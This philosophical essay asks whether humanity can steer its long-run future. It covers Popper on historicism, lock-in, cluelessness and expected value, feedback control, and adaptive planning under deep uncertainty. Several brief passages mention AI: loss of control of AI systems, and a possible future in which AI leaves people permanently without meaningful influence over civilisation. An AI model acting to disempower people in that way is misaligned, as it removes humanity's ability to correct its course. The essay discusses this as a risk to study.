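# Can humanity control a future it cannot foresee?

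## The difference between knowing the future and controlling it

The long-run future begins some centuries from now, where ordinary planning ends, and lasts as long as there is anyone to live in it. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman suggest that life could survive for millions of years on Earth and plausibly for trillions in space. The trajectory of civilisation is the course it takes over that time, including how good or bad it is at each point. Philosophers, social scientists and, more recently, researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether people can deliberately steer that trajectory. Much of the interest comes from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, because the view has little practical use unless people can influence that future.

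People usually doubt that humanity can control its future because nobody can say what people will discover in the next few centuries, and past discoveries have upset many hopes. In *On the emergence of history's reins* (2024), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas point to nuclear weapons, social media and climate change, and remark that the modern world does not look especially close to what people in the 1870s wanted for their great-great-grandchildren.

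In 1963, Dennis Gabor, the physicist who invented holography, gave a well-known reply to this doubt: "The future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented." TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it* reprints the quotation.

1. Nobody can know now what people will discover over the coming centuries.
2. Controlling how things turn out does not require that knowledge.
3. So ignorance of future discoveries does not show that the future is out of human hands.

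This conclusion removes only one reason for thinking that people cannot control the future. The philosopher Karl Popper, writing during the Second World War, argued for a stronger one. Bailly, in *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, Chapters 1-3*, quotes Popper's verdict that sweeping historical prophecies are "entirely beyond the scope of scientific method", and the sentence that follows it: "The future depends on ourselves, and we do not depend on any historical necessity." Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history obeys laws that let people predict its course. Even if he was right that there are no such laws, the future could depend on what people do without turning out as any of them want.

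Don Norman, a writer on design, makes a similar point against Gabor in *You can't predict the future by inventing it*. Norman agrees that inventions can change the future but argues that nobody can predict their long-term impact. Inventors would then have plenty of influence but perhaps no control, so much depends on the second premise and on what "control" means in it.

### Not known and not yet decided

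Knowing the future and controlling it are easy to confuse, partly because "uncertain" has two meanings. *Uncertainty and Control* (Hansson, 2017) calls ignorance of a fact epistemic uncertainty and an unmade decision agentive uncertainty. Someone who is uncertain whether a book is a translation or an English original has epistemic uncertainty, because no decision of hers can change the answer. If she is uncertain whether she will read the book, it would be odd to say that she lacks information. She has not made up her mind, so her uncertainty is agentive. The same question can involve a different kind of uncertainty for different people. Before a teacher has decided a student's grade, for example, the uncertainty is agentive for the teacher and epistemic for the student.

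People who call the future uncertain usually mean that they do not know what will happen. But some of it is unknown because nobody has decided it yet, and this does not show that people cannot control it. For example, a teacher may not know what grade she will give an essay because she has not decided yet, but she still controls the grade.

The teacher example does not carry over directly to civilisation, because no individual is in the teacher's position. None of us knows what billions of other people will do. Each of us is like the outsider in Hansson's account, an observer or adviser who cannot make the agent's decisions and has to treat them as facts to estimate. The long-run future would be undecided, in the teacher's sense, only for humanity as a whole, which is an unusual agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives,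 and that its "goals" emerge from culture, markets and the spread of ideas. The paper therefore treats control at this scale as a "collective capacity to set and reset goals". Whether humanity has much of that capacity is a factual question that a definition cannot settle.

People can also be wrong about which sort of uncertainty they face. Hansson's everyday case is a woman who plans to go to the gym twice a week and wonders whether to buy a yearly card. If attendance is up to her, the card saves money. If she looks at herself as she would at any other beginner, she will remember that most of them stop going, and pay by the visit. Either choice is reasonable. Other cases are clear mistakes. A secret agent resolves never to talk under torture, so she volunteers for a dangerous mission although she knows more secrets than her colleagues. She treats her silence as already decided, when it may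 not be within her control. Another of Hansson's characters makes the opposite mistake. After several drinks, she tells herself that trying to resist temptation is meaningless, and so gives up control she might have had.

Both mistakes have counterparts in politics. Popper observed that if everyone believes a war is inevitable, that belief may bring it about. Planners with too much faith in their own resolve resemble the secret agent. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) rejects both "the illusion of full control and the resignation of fatalism". It recommends replacing forecasts with maps of possible futures that show where they branch.

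### Influence, control and prediction

Influence means making a difference to what happens, intentionally or not. Control, or steering, is influence that reliably moves outcomes toward a chosen goal. Prediction means having good grounds beforehand for expecting one outcome over others. The three tend to go together in daily life, so it is easy to assume that someone who lacks one lacks them all.

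People in a packed crowd influence its movement without controlling it. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona, Spain, in four different years. More than 5,000 people squeeze into a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide, reaching close to six people per square metre. Once the density passed about four per square metre, groups of hundreds began to move together in loops that took some 18 seconds each. No outside sound, sight or push set the rhythm. Each person affects the group's motion by pressing on their neighbours, but the group, which can weigh more than ten tons, follows a path that no member chose. When a security team later split the crowd in two, both halves kept circling, but faster.

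Foreseeing the crowd's motion would not by itself let anyone control it. The motion starts abruptly, and Gu and colleagues propose that organisers watch for its onset on camera to get early warning of dangerous surges. An organiser might be able to act on the warning, but someone wedged in the middle of the square could do very little.

A thermostat, by contrast, keeps a room near a chosen temperature without a weather forecast. It works by feedback: when the temperature drifts from the setting, the heating comes on or goes off to reduce the gap. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, analyses an older feedback device, the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. If a mill owner connects another loom, the engine slows, two spinning balls sink inward, and a valve lets in more steam. Nobody needs to know in advance when the extra loom will arrive. Weinberger points out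 that the engine's speed still varies somewhat with the load, contrary to the textbook account that the governor holds it constant. The governor matches the supply of steam to the demand for it. This sort of control keeps a quantity within a tolerable range as circumstances change.

Still, the designer of a thermostat had to know that heating warms a room, because a thermostat wired backwards will heat a room that is already hot. To control something, a person needs knowledge of the form "if I do this, that will follow", even if she has no idea what else will happen. Popper's "social engineer" wants the same kind of knowledge. He asks what steps would avoid an economic depression or make the distribution of wealth more equal, rather than what the destiny of man is. *Political Science and Prevision* (de Jouvenel, 1965) sets out similar requirements for any action. An action is voluntary if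 it aims at a pictured outcome and rational if it is likely to cause that outcome. Prudence also requires the actor to allow for circumstances outside her control and for the conflicting moves of others.

The second premise of the argument therefore needs a qualification. People can control an outcome without knowing what discoveries are coming, but they need some idea of what their own actions will do. They often have that idea over a few years. Norman denies that anyone has it for an invention's effects several decades later. If the same is true of laws, treaties and institutions, the thermostat example is much less reassuring than it seems.

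### Path dependence and lock-in

Controlling a room's temperature also differs from controlling a civilisation's future because the room's past has almost no lasting effect. If someone opens a window for an hour and then shuts it, the temperature returns to where it was. Much of history is path dependent, meaning that later outcomes depend on which of several earlier courses people took. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reviews how social scientists use the idea. They use "lock-in" for the processes that make a choice hard to reverse once people have settled into it. The choice need not have been the best one available. Often it sticks because everyone has coordinated around it or has already spent money on it, and a small accident may have determined the initial choice.

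In work on the long-run future, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define an important feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. Suppose that four forms of world government each have a 25 per cent chance of prevailing, and a treaty raises the chance of one of them to 97 per cent. The treaty has then locked in the form of government. Human extinction also counts as lock-in under this definition, as does the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if it makes global coordination permanently impossible.

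The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it raises the question of who is unable to change them, which has no clear answer if, for example, those in charge have been built not to want change. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), adds the case of powerful people who could remake their society at any time but never will. He considers this case among the central ones, but Ord's wording excludes it. Proponents of the probabilistic definition admit that it also has a flaw, since it does not distinguish a rash decision to impose one's current best guess from the considered view of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

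MacAskill regards lock-in as just a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary. If the United States or China came to dominate the world after AI became far more capable than people, the winner's system of government might change many times. But which country had won could still affect how good the distant future was likely to be.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define these probabilities by what an observer would expect after watching millions of civilisations like ours, rather than by anyone's present guesses. For this observer, only things like the weather and the exact DNA of future people remain random. Some feature of the future could therefore already be locked in without anyone alive knowing it. We would then be uncertain about something already settled, as a reader might be about whether a book is a translation.

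### Five claims about the long-run future

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address how much of the future is left to decide by listing five claims about what will happen to intelligent life.

| Claim | What happens | Is the outcome determined? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humanity almost certainly dies out within a million years | Already |
| Darwinian convergence | Intelligent life spreads through the stars and evolves rapidly toward maximal reproductive fitness | Already |
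| Moral convergence | Moral reflection reliably leads intelligent life to one "higher" goal, such as the happiness of all creatures | Already |
| Permanent unpredictability | At no point can anyone predict what intelligent beings will choose to do in the next 1,000 years | Never |
| Stabilisation | It is possible to stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, in any of many shapes | Not yet, but it could be relatively soon |

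If humanity is heading for extinction, Darwinian convergence or moral convergence, people could fail to foresee the discoveries along the way and still have no control over the outcome. Their failure to foresee discoveries therefore doesn't prove whether the future is open or closed.

Permanent unpredictability would leave every generation free to make its own choices, but it is discouraging for anyone who hopes to steer the long-run future, because later generations may reverse whatever earlier ones chose. The future is both open now and capable of being settled by what people do only if the stabilisation claim is true. MacAskill compares this to a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict where the ball will land while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in some slot.

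Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend the stabilisation claim by arguing that institutions run on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could preserve a set of goals and pursue them for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that such stability is feasible, but say little about how likely it is. They think permanent unpredictability is improbable, but grant that one could make a reasonable case for any of the three predetermined outcomes. They also grant that the future may be less contingent than the claim suggests. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals its own founders could not later change, and perhaps most people would arrive at similar ideas of the good if they thought for long enough.

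### What control needs

The future can be open without people being able to control it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas name three barriers to choosing between long-run trajectories: people understand little about how their actions affect these trajectories, many care mostly about the short term, and they struggle to work together. They see these barriers as matters of degree. The framers of the American constitution, the campaigners against slavery and the founders of the United Nations all tried to shape the world on a large scale. Some had significant success, but all of these efforts had important consequences that nobody expected.

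Controlling the long-run future requires at least five things. One is the ability to tell an improvement from a mistake. Even a goal as broad as a "human-centred" future can mean either that people keep the main decisions or that their wellbeing and values guide what happens, and one can happen without the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a possible future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Another requirement is a way to notice errors and correct them before they become irreversible.

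People must also be able to direct technology. Seeing the error will not help if technology follows a fixed course whatever anyone chooses, or if people cannot coordinate well enough to resist competition. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the example of factory farming, which many people find repugnant but which grew out of market forces and millions of separate preferences for eating meat. Finally, the effects have to last. A reform that fades after three generations may do those generations a great deal of good, but it does not change the long-run trajectory.

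## What cannot be foreseen, and whether it leaves us unable to choose

Popper published *The Poverty of Historicism* as a book in 1957, and in its preface he gave an argument that he had not yet worked out during the war. His earlier work, he wrote, had shown only that historicism was a poor method. He now thought he could refute it on purely logical grounds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through the five steps:

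1. The growth of human knowledge has a strong influence on the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper found this claim convincing in itself: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. Anyone who clearly understood in 1957 what it would be and how it would work would already have discovered it, so it would have been part of what was known in 1957.

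Popper later published a formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. Roughly, to predict the answer it will reach tomorrow, a computer would have to do tomorrow's calculation today, and it would then already have the answer. Popper credited the technique to Alan Turing, as the longtermism critic Vaden Masrani notes in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. The proof applies only to predicting one's own results. A chemistry teacher can say in September what her class will know by June because she already knows it, but nobody already knows what humanity will discover.

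Popper also relies on a forecast of his own, that knowledge will keep growing and shaping history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* calls this "extremely likely". That is surely right, but the reason to believe it is that knowledge has always grown and shaped history.

### What forecasters can still say

Popper immediately added that his conclusion rules out forecasts only to the extent that they depend on the growth of knowledge. An economist can still predict that one thing will happen if another does. McDonough gives the example of a forecast that certain tax cuts will make the American economy grow by 2 to 3 per cent over the next year, barring catastrophes. Nobody could make such a definite forecast for fifty years ahead.

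Astronomers seem to do much better, since they can date eclipses far in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper's explanation is that they combine a conditional law with the knowledge that its conditions hold. Over long periods this works only for a system that is isolated, stationary and repetitive, which describes the solar system but not human society. Even the solar system stays that way only while people leave it alone. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with Walker, the physicist David Deutsch remarks that a forecast of the orbit of Mars assumes that nobody will learn how to move the planet and want to do it.

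Deutsch's main example is energy. In 1900 physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could supply power. Suppose someone had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming. He might have concluded that people would soon stop burning much coal and that the planet would not warm. He would still have been wrong, because he could not have foreseen the environmental movement that opposed nuclear power. So new moral and political ideas, as well as new science, can upset forecasts.

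Some forecasts survive new discoveries because they rest on physical limits. If physicists are right about energy, nobody will ever build a perpetual motion machine. But the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2012) cautions in *The problem of future knowledge* that people learn what is possible only from the science of their day. Splitting the atom, for example, once sounded like a contradiction in terms.

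Rescher sees no inherent problem in predicting that people will make a certain discovery, but he thinks it is hard to predict what they will discover in detail. Someone might reasonably expect doctors to find a cure for a particular disease within fifty years, but anyone who could describe the cure in full could use it now. People often lack the concepts they would need to describe a future discovery. The ancients did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, and they could not have understood these facts if someone had told them.

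Forecasters are more likely to be right when they give less detail. Rescher uses the example of estimating a tree's height. We might guess about 25 feet, be virtually certain that it is between 15 and 35 feet, and be completely certain that it is between one inch and 100 yards. Many long-run forecasts are as vague as that last estimate. It is fairly safe to predict that people will discover new ways to kill each other in large numbers. That prediction may be a good enough reason to pay for hospitals and treaties, but nobody could use it to decide which laboratory to inspect.

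Rescher thinks that the most important discoveries are also the hardest to foresee, partly because really new ideas tend to sound foolish. He cites Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, who responded to Frederick Soddy's speculations about atomic bombs by calling it "highly improbable" that there was much subatomic energy to tap. I think the example proves less than Rescher wants, because Soddy was right, and H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel by 1914. A few people did foresee this kind of weapon, although others had no reliable way to tell whom to believe.

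Some famous forecasts failed because people learned something new and used it to escape an outcome they did not want, not because they lost control. Thomas Malthus expected mass starvation because he could not know how much food later farmers would learn to grow. McDonough suggests that Karl Marx even helped to defeat his own prediction of revolution, since capitalists could read his account of their system's faults and correct them in time.

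### The argument against longtermism

Masrani turns Popper's argument on longtermists, including their estimates of how many people will ever live. In a revised version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill multiplied a number of centuries by a number of lives per century in six scenarios. The totals ran from 10^14 lives, if humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species and stays on Earth, to 10^45, if digital minds fill the Milky Way. Masrani objects that each total depends on extending a trend without limit, when trends, unlike physical laws, do not hold everywhere and always. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at fifty.

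Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended longtermism by comparing it to planning for climate change. He thought predicting dangerous AI was harder than predicting the climate of 2100, but not a different kind of task. Masrani answers that the tasks do differ in kind, because climate scientists use laws of nature and AI forecasters have only trends.

This difference is real, but smaller than Masrani suggests. A climate scientist can use physical laws to estimate how much warming to expect from a given amount of carbon dioxide, but not how much people will emit in 2090, which depends on inventions and elections. Her forecast is therefore conditional, and Popper did not object to conditional forecasts. "If people build AI systems of this sort without that safeguard, they will probably lose control of them" is also conditional, though the evidence for it is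 much weaker than the evidence for the greenhouse effect. Masrani's example of a completely nonsensical prediction is that people will have AGI within fifty years. By Rescher's standard it makes sense, because it is only a prediction that people will make a discovery, with no attempt to describe it.

Some critics go further than Popper and deny that anyone can give even rough odds for a discovery. Their example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the seventeenth-century claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a gap. By September 1994 he had almost given up on repairing it, and then one morning he saw how. Nobody understood the problem better, yet he thought he had failed when he was almost at the answer. These critics argue that if Wiles could not tell how close he was, nobody can tell how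 close we are to any other discovery, or how likely it is.

One surprise can't establish that much. A forecaster who gives good odds should still expect some unlikely things to happen, and Wiles was deciding whether to carry on, not estimating a probability. An opponent of the argument suggested a bet on whether a commercially viable fusion plant would be running by 2030. The bet pays a hundred times the stake on either side. If you had no idea of the odds, you would not care which side you got, but most people would care a great deal. A defender of the Wiles example replied that this preference describes only the bettor's feelings, not the state of the science. But if people with these feelings regularly win their bets, their feelings must be related to the science. We can check this for forecasts about the next few years, but not for the next few centuries, because nobody has a record of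 forecasting that far ahead.

Deutsch accepts a probability only when it comes from a good explanation. Astronomers can calculate the chance that something from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years, but not the chance that something from elsewhere in the galaxy will. He therefore rejects Toby Ord's estimate, in *The Precipice*, of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next century.

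If Deutsch is right, longtermists would have to give up their numerical estimates, but it would not follow that people have no control over the future. Popper still thought people should try to improve society, through "piecemeal social engineering", in which they pursue one specific goal at a time, watch for bad side effects and correct them. He thought planning a whole society from a blueprint was hopeless, because the planners would have to allow for knowledge that nobody has yet. An energy plan written in 1900 for the next five hundred years would have been useless by 1950, but a rule that the government must review its energy policy every ten years would still have worked. Popper's argument therefore rules out only long-term plans that nobody revises.

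But people can correct a policy only if they notice its effects. Many of those effects may arrive centuries later, when nobody is looking for them or could trace them to the policy. This is a more serious problem for control than any Popper raises.

### Cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem of unforeseeable consequences in his 2000 paper "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". Consequentialists believe that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, however distant. Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a remote ancestor of Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and people who do a kindness today know just as little about what will come of it.

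Even trivial acts affect which people will exist, because a delay of a few seconds can change which sperm reaches an egg, and those people affect who exists after them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present an argument against consequentialism based on this reasoning. Hitler also changed who would later exist, on an enormous scale, so a consequentialist could hardly say whether he acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. He obviously did act wrongly, so, according to this argument, consequentialism is false.

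Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, points out that non-consequentialists face this problem too, because consequences matter to some extent on any plausible moral theory. They certainly matter to anyone who wants to steer the long-run future, since that means choosing acts for their distant effects.

A post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good as effectively as possible, offers one reply. It borrows Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, and argues that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether anyone can keep track of it. On this view, consequentialism might be true even if nobody could follow it. That may be right, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to influence the future.

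The post's other, more useful reply is that enormous unseen effects need not change our ordinary judgements of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In "Cluelessness" (2016), Greaves explains when this is and isn't true.

Suppose a man is deciding whether to help an elderly woman across a road. Helping her will hold up a car for a few seconds, which may change who is conceived that night and eventually lead to another Hitler. But walking on could lead to another Hitler too, and for every story in which helping ends in disaster, there is an equally likely story in which not helping does. In this kind of case, called simple cluelessness, the unforeseeable effects cancel out in the calculation, so he should help her because she wants to get across.

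The reasoning uses a principle of indifference, under which possibilities count as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. Lenman distrusted it, and philosophers have long known that it can give inconsistent answers. A good effect has a probability of one half if the possibilities are "good" and "bad", but one third if "neutral" is added. Greaves therefore uses the principle only for cases like the road, where the possibilities on each side match.

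Buying bed nets to protect children from malaria, by contrast, involves complex cluelessness: the reasons on each side are real but different, and nothing guarantees that they balance. The nets save lives, which could raise the population, or lower it if parents who expect their children to survive decide to have fewer. In a talk that Masrani quotes, Greaves admits to not knowing which would happen, or whether a larger population would be a good thing. Population size could affect economic growth, the chances of peace and the risk of human extinction. Greaves reports feeling "thoroughly clueless about even the sign" of the long-run effects.

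Masrani dismisses cluelessness as just the inability to see into the future, and argues that evidence is only supposed to show us which theories are wrong. But a donor still has to choose between bed nets and something else, and telling her that nobody could have known better doesn't help her choose. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, by contrast, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases doesn't hold up, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. Even the road example is arguably less symmetrical than it looks. People who receive help may become more helpful themselves, for example, which gives some reason to expect lasting effects in one direction.

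### A chance somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6

A small calculation makes the difference clearer. Suppose that an act brings a sure benefit of 1 and also has a long-run effect, which will be either +1000 or −1000. Doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the chance that the long-run effect is good, the act's expected value is

1 + 1000p − 1000(1 − p) = 2000p − 999.

In a case of simple cluelessness, p is 0.5, so the expected value is 1 and the act is worth doing for its small, certain benefit. In a case of complex cluelessness, the evidence may support no estimate of p more exact than "between 0.4 and 0.6", which puts the expected value anywhere between −199 and +201.

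Doubling the sure benefit hardly helps. The expected value then runs from −198 to +202, and we still can't tell whether to act. The benefit would have to be more than 200 for the expected value to be positive at every probability in the range.

If we treat p as 0.5, the middle of the range, our choice depends on the range's exact limits. Had we judged the evidence to support anything from 0.39 to 0.6, the middle would be 0.495, the expected value would be −9, and we should do nothing. It is hard to believe that anyone could defend 0.4 over 0.39 as the lower limit when the question is how an act will turn out over thousands of years.

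Philosophers disagree about how to choose when they know only a range of probabilities. A very cautious person would do nothing because of the −199. Others think one option is better than another only if it does better at every probability in the range. By that rule, neither acting nor doing nothing is better, so a person may do either. She can still choose, but she can't claim to control the outcome, whichever she picks.

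This assumes that long-run effects stay large. If the long-run effect were +2 or −2, the expected value would range from 0.6 to 1.4, and we should clearly act. J. J. C. Smart, a consequentialist, thought that effects usually fade, like ripples on a pond. If so, we would avoid cluelessness, but only because nobody could influence the distant future.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The calculation also assumes that we can list the possible effects. In a series of essays published in 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people who want to do good for the whole of the future can't list them, because there are many possible outcomes they have never thought of and others they understand only vaguely. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness. Rescher's remarks about missing concepts show how it could arise. A Roman engineer wondering about the distant effects of burning coal could not have estimated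 the chance of global warming, even wrongly, because he had no notion of carbon dioxide.

Suppose we allow a 1 per cent chance of an outcome that nobody has imagined, whose value could be anywhere from −100,000 to +100,000. The range of expected values then grows by about 1000 in each direction. We also have no real grounds for choosing 1 per cent or 100,000.

We can't assume that the unimagined outcomes cancel out, as they do when someone crosses a road, because the outcomes people have thought of are not a random sample of all the possible ones. They are the ones that are easy to imagine, or that someone had a reason to study, and we don't know which way this tilts the result. DiGiovanni also doubts that intuition is reliable here. A doctor or an investor with good instincts has seen many of her decisions turn out well or badly, but nobody has had that experience with decisions about the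 whole future. DiGiovanni concludes that people who care impartially about all consequences should suspend judgement about which acts are better overall.

Control requires less than this, because the goal need not be to make the total of everything that ever happens as good as possible. A government that wants to prevent an accidental nuclear launch has to know what makes such launches less likely. It might succeed for centuries without anyone knowing whether this made the world better overall. Cluelessness is a bigger problem for broader goals. "A future guided by people's wellbeing and values", for example, is nearly as broad as the total that DiGiovanni says nobody can estimate.

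### What people can still choose

Greaves has tentatively suggested that cluelessness favours longtermism. The long-run effects of bed nets are obscure, but we may be able to foresee whether the long-run effects of some other acts are good or bad. The usual example is reducing the risk of human extinction. Masrani objects that this is circular, because Greaves identifies such acts by looking at what longtermists already fund. I think the objection is only partly fair. Extinction is permanent whatever longtermists think about it, which is a good reason to expect its effects to last.

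Even so, we would need to know that the future is worth having. Someone who can't tell whether it will contain more happiness or more misery can't tell whether saving it would be good, so their estimate of the value of saving it is again a range that includes zero. Someone who only wants people to keep making the main decisions can choose more easily, because people must survive to make them.

We can also know that extinction is bad without knowing how to avoid it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing beads from an urn. Most of the beads are white and harmless, but a black one would destroy civilisation, so Bostrom thinks we should draw more slowly and inspect each bead closely before using it. Deutsch replies that we should draw faster, because every white bead makes some of the black ones less dangerous. Both agree that extinction would be terrible, but they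 give opposite advice about research.

Another reply is that some actions improve later decisions whatever people go on to discover. Deutsch's advice is of this kind. He argues that fundamental knowledge can protect us even from dangers that nobody has heard of yet. Past civilisations, he says, could have saved themselves with slightly better hygiene or irrigation, and none of them died from too much science. This may be good advice, but it is odd coming from a critic of prophecy, because it relies on a past trend that could stop.

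The reply works best when people can learn more before they commit themselves. In the earlier example, the act had a long-run effect of +1000 or −1000. If we could give up 5 units of value to run a study that reveals which it will be, we would then act only if the news was good. The expected value of this plan is 1001p − 5, which ranges from about 395 to about 596. Since this is always positive, we should run the study even though we have no idea whether to do the act. Economists call this kind of gain option value.

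The study has to be fairly reliable, though. If it gives the right answer only 60 per cent of the time, the expected value at the low end of the range falls to about −4.5, and we are clueless again. The study also can't have large long-run effects of its own, as research into dangerous technologies often does. And the answer has to come in time. No study can wait five hundred years to see how a law turned out, so anyone who relies on this reply is assuming that serious mistakes will become apparent early.

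## Steering without a forecast

A simple model of feedback shows how early people need to notice their mistakes. Suppose they want to keep some quantity, such as the height of a lake, at a chosen level. Its deviation from that level changes once per step:

next deviation = present deviation + correction + shock

Each shock is unpredictable, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the size of a typical deviation.

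If nobody corrects for them, independent shocks accumulate because their variances add up. When each shock has a variance of 1, the total variance after 100 steps is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, and both keep growing. If someone sees each deviation and cancels it at once, only the latest shock remains. The standard deviation then stays at 1 for as long as she keeps correcting, and she doesn't have to predict any of the shocks.

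Now suppose that her measurements arrive 24 steps late. The best she can do is cancel each shock when she learns of it. The latest 25 shocks are always still in the system, so the standard deviation settles at √25, or 5. She also has to remember which corrections she has already made, or she will overcorrect, like someone who keeps turning up a slow shower until it scalds him. If she ignores her earlier corrections and corrects more than about 6 per cent of the reported deviation at every step, the swings will keep growing.

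Weak corrections do as much harm as late measurements. If she sees every deviation immediately but can remove only 2 per cent of it per step, the standard deviation again settles at about 5. The problem is worse if the shocks push mostly in one direction. If they average 0.5 and her largest correction is 0.3, the deviation grows by about 0.2 per step and reaches about 20 after 100 steps, however carefully she measures it.

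People can cope with shocks that nobody predicted if they detect them soon enough and have an effective enough response. In the campaign that eradicated smallpox, health workers looked for new cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. They could not predict where the disease would appear a year later, but they found outbreaks quickly and had a vaccine that worked. The last naturally acquired case occurred in 1977.

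### Enough responses, and small ones

A thermostat that can only switch on a heater is useless in a heatwave. More generally, the number of responses available to a regulator limits what it can achieve. This is the law of requisite variety, set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

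Suppose that nine disturbances can occur, that the regulator has three responses, and that under any one response each disturbance leads to a different outcome. The regulator must then use the same response for at least three disturbances, so at least three different outcomes are possible. To get the same outcome every time, it needs nine responses.

This limit holds only if each disturbance needs its own response, and some responses work against many. Quarantine can slow an infectious disease that doctors have never seen before, and a store of grain helps after a drought, a flood or a war. Nobody can list the disturbances that future discoveries will bring, let alone prepare for them one by one, so people have a reason to invest in general-purpose responses.

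Human affairs may also be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow into large ones. For example, a delay of a few seconds can change who is conceived. In their 1990 paper "Controlling Chaos", the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that this sensitivity can help in controlling a chaotic system, even though it seems to make control impossible.

In a standard model of an animal population, if x is this year's population as a fraction of the largest possible one, next year's is 3.9x(1 − x). The population could in principle stay at about 0.744 forever, but any small departure from that value nearly doubles each year. A measurement error of 0.001 makes a forecast worthless after about ten years.

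A manager who can slightly alter the growth rate of 3.9 can still hold the population steady. She waits until the population comes close to 0.744, as it eventually will. If it is 0.001 too high, it would fall too low the next year, so she raises the growth rate to 3.91 for one year, which brings the population back to 0.744 almost exactly. She makes a new adjustment each year, and tiny ones are enough because small changes have large effects on the population.

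But the method works only if the manager can measure the population accurately and knows how it responds to her adjustments. Even then, she can hold it only in a pattern it already comes close to on its own. Civilisation may never come close to the same state twice, in which case nobody could wait for a state to recur or learn from the last time it occurred. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed that some unpredictable systems can be controlled, but they did not show that history is one of them.

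### Plans that allow for many futures

Planners face a harder problem than the lake-keeper because they often don't know what kinds of shocks to expect or how large they will be. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* uses "deep uncertainty" for situations where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely different events are or which outcomes matter most.

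Planners have traditionally picked the most likely future and designed the best plan for it, as Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) explain in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Such a plan is likely to fail if the future turns out differently. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed an alternative called robust decision-making. They use a computer to test a plan in thousands of possible futures, look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

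Suppose a town must choose a sea wall. The table gives the total cost of each plan, including flood damage, in millions of pounds. A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the best plan for the future that actually happens.

| Plan | Cost if the sea rises slowly | Cost if the sea rises quickly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Low wall with foundations wide enough to raise it later | 15 | 60 | 10 |

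The wall with wide foundations is not the cheapest option in any one future, but the town will never regret it much. It is also the cheapest on average for anyone who puts the chance of a slow rise between about 22 and 89 per cent, so councillors who disagree strongly about the odds can still agree on the wall. This improves on the cases of cluelessness in which a small change in the odds reversed the decision. It works because a good compromise happens to be available and because the town can list the futures that matter. Lempert's computer can likewise test only the futures that somebody's model can produce.

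The wide foundations are useful because the town can change its plan later. Haasnoot and her co-authors develop this idea into a method they call adaptive pathways. For each policy, planners work out the conditions under which it would stop meeting its objectives, and decide in advance what they could do next. They then choose what to monitor and set a trigger, a value at which they must act. They need only a rough estimate of when a policy will stop working, such as "in about 50 years, but possibly in 40 or 60".

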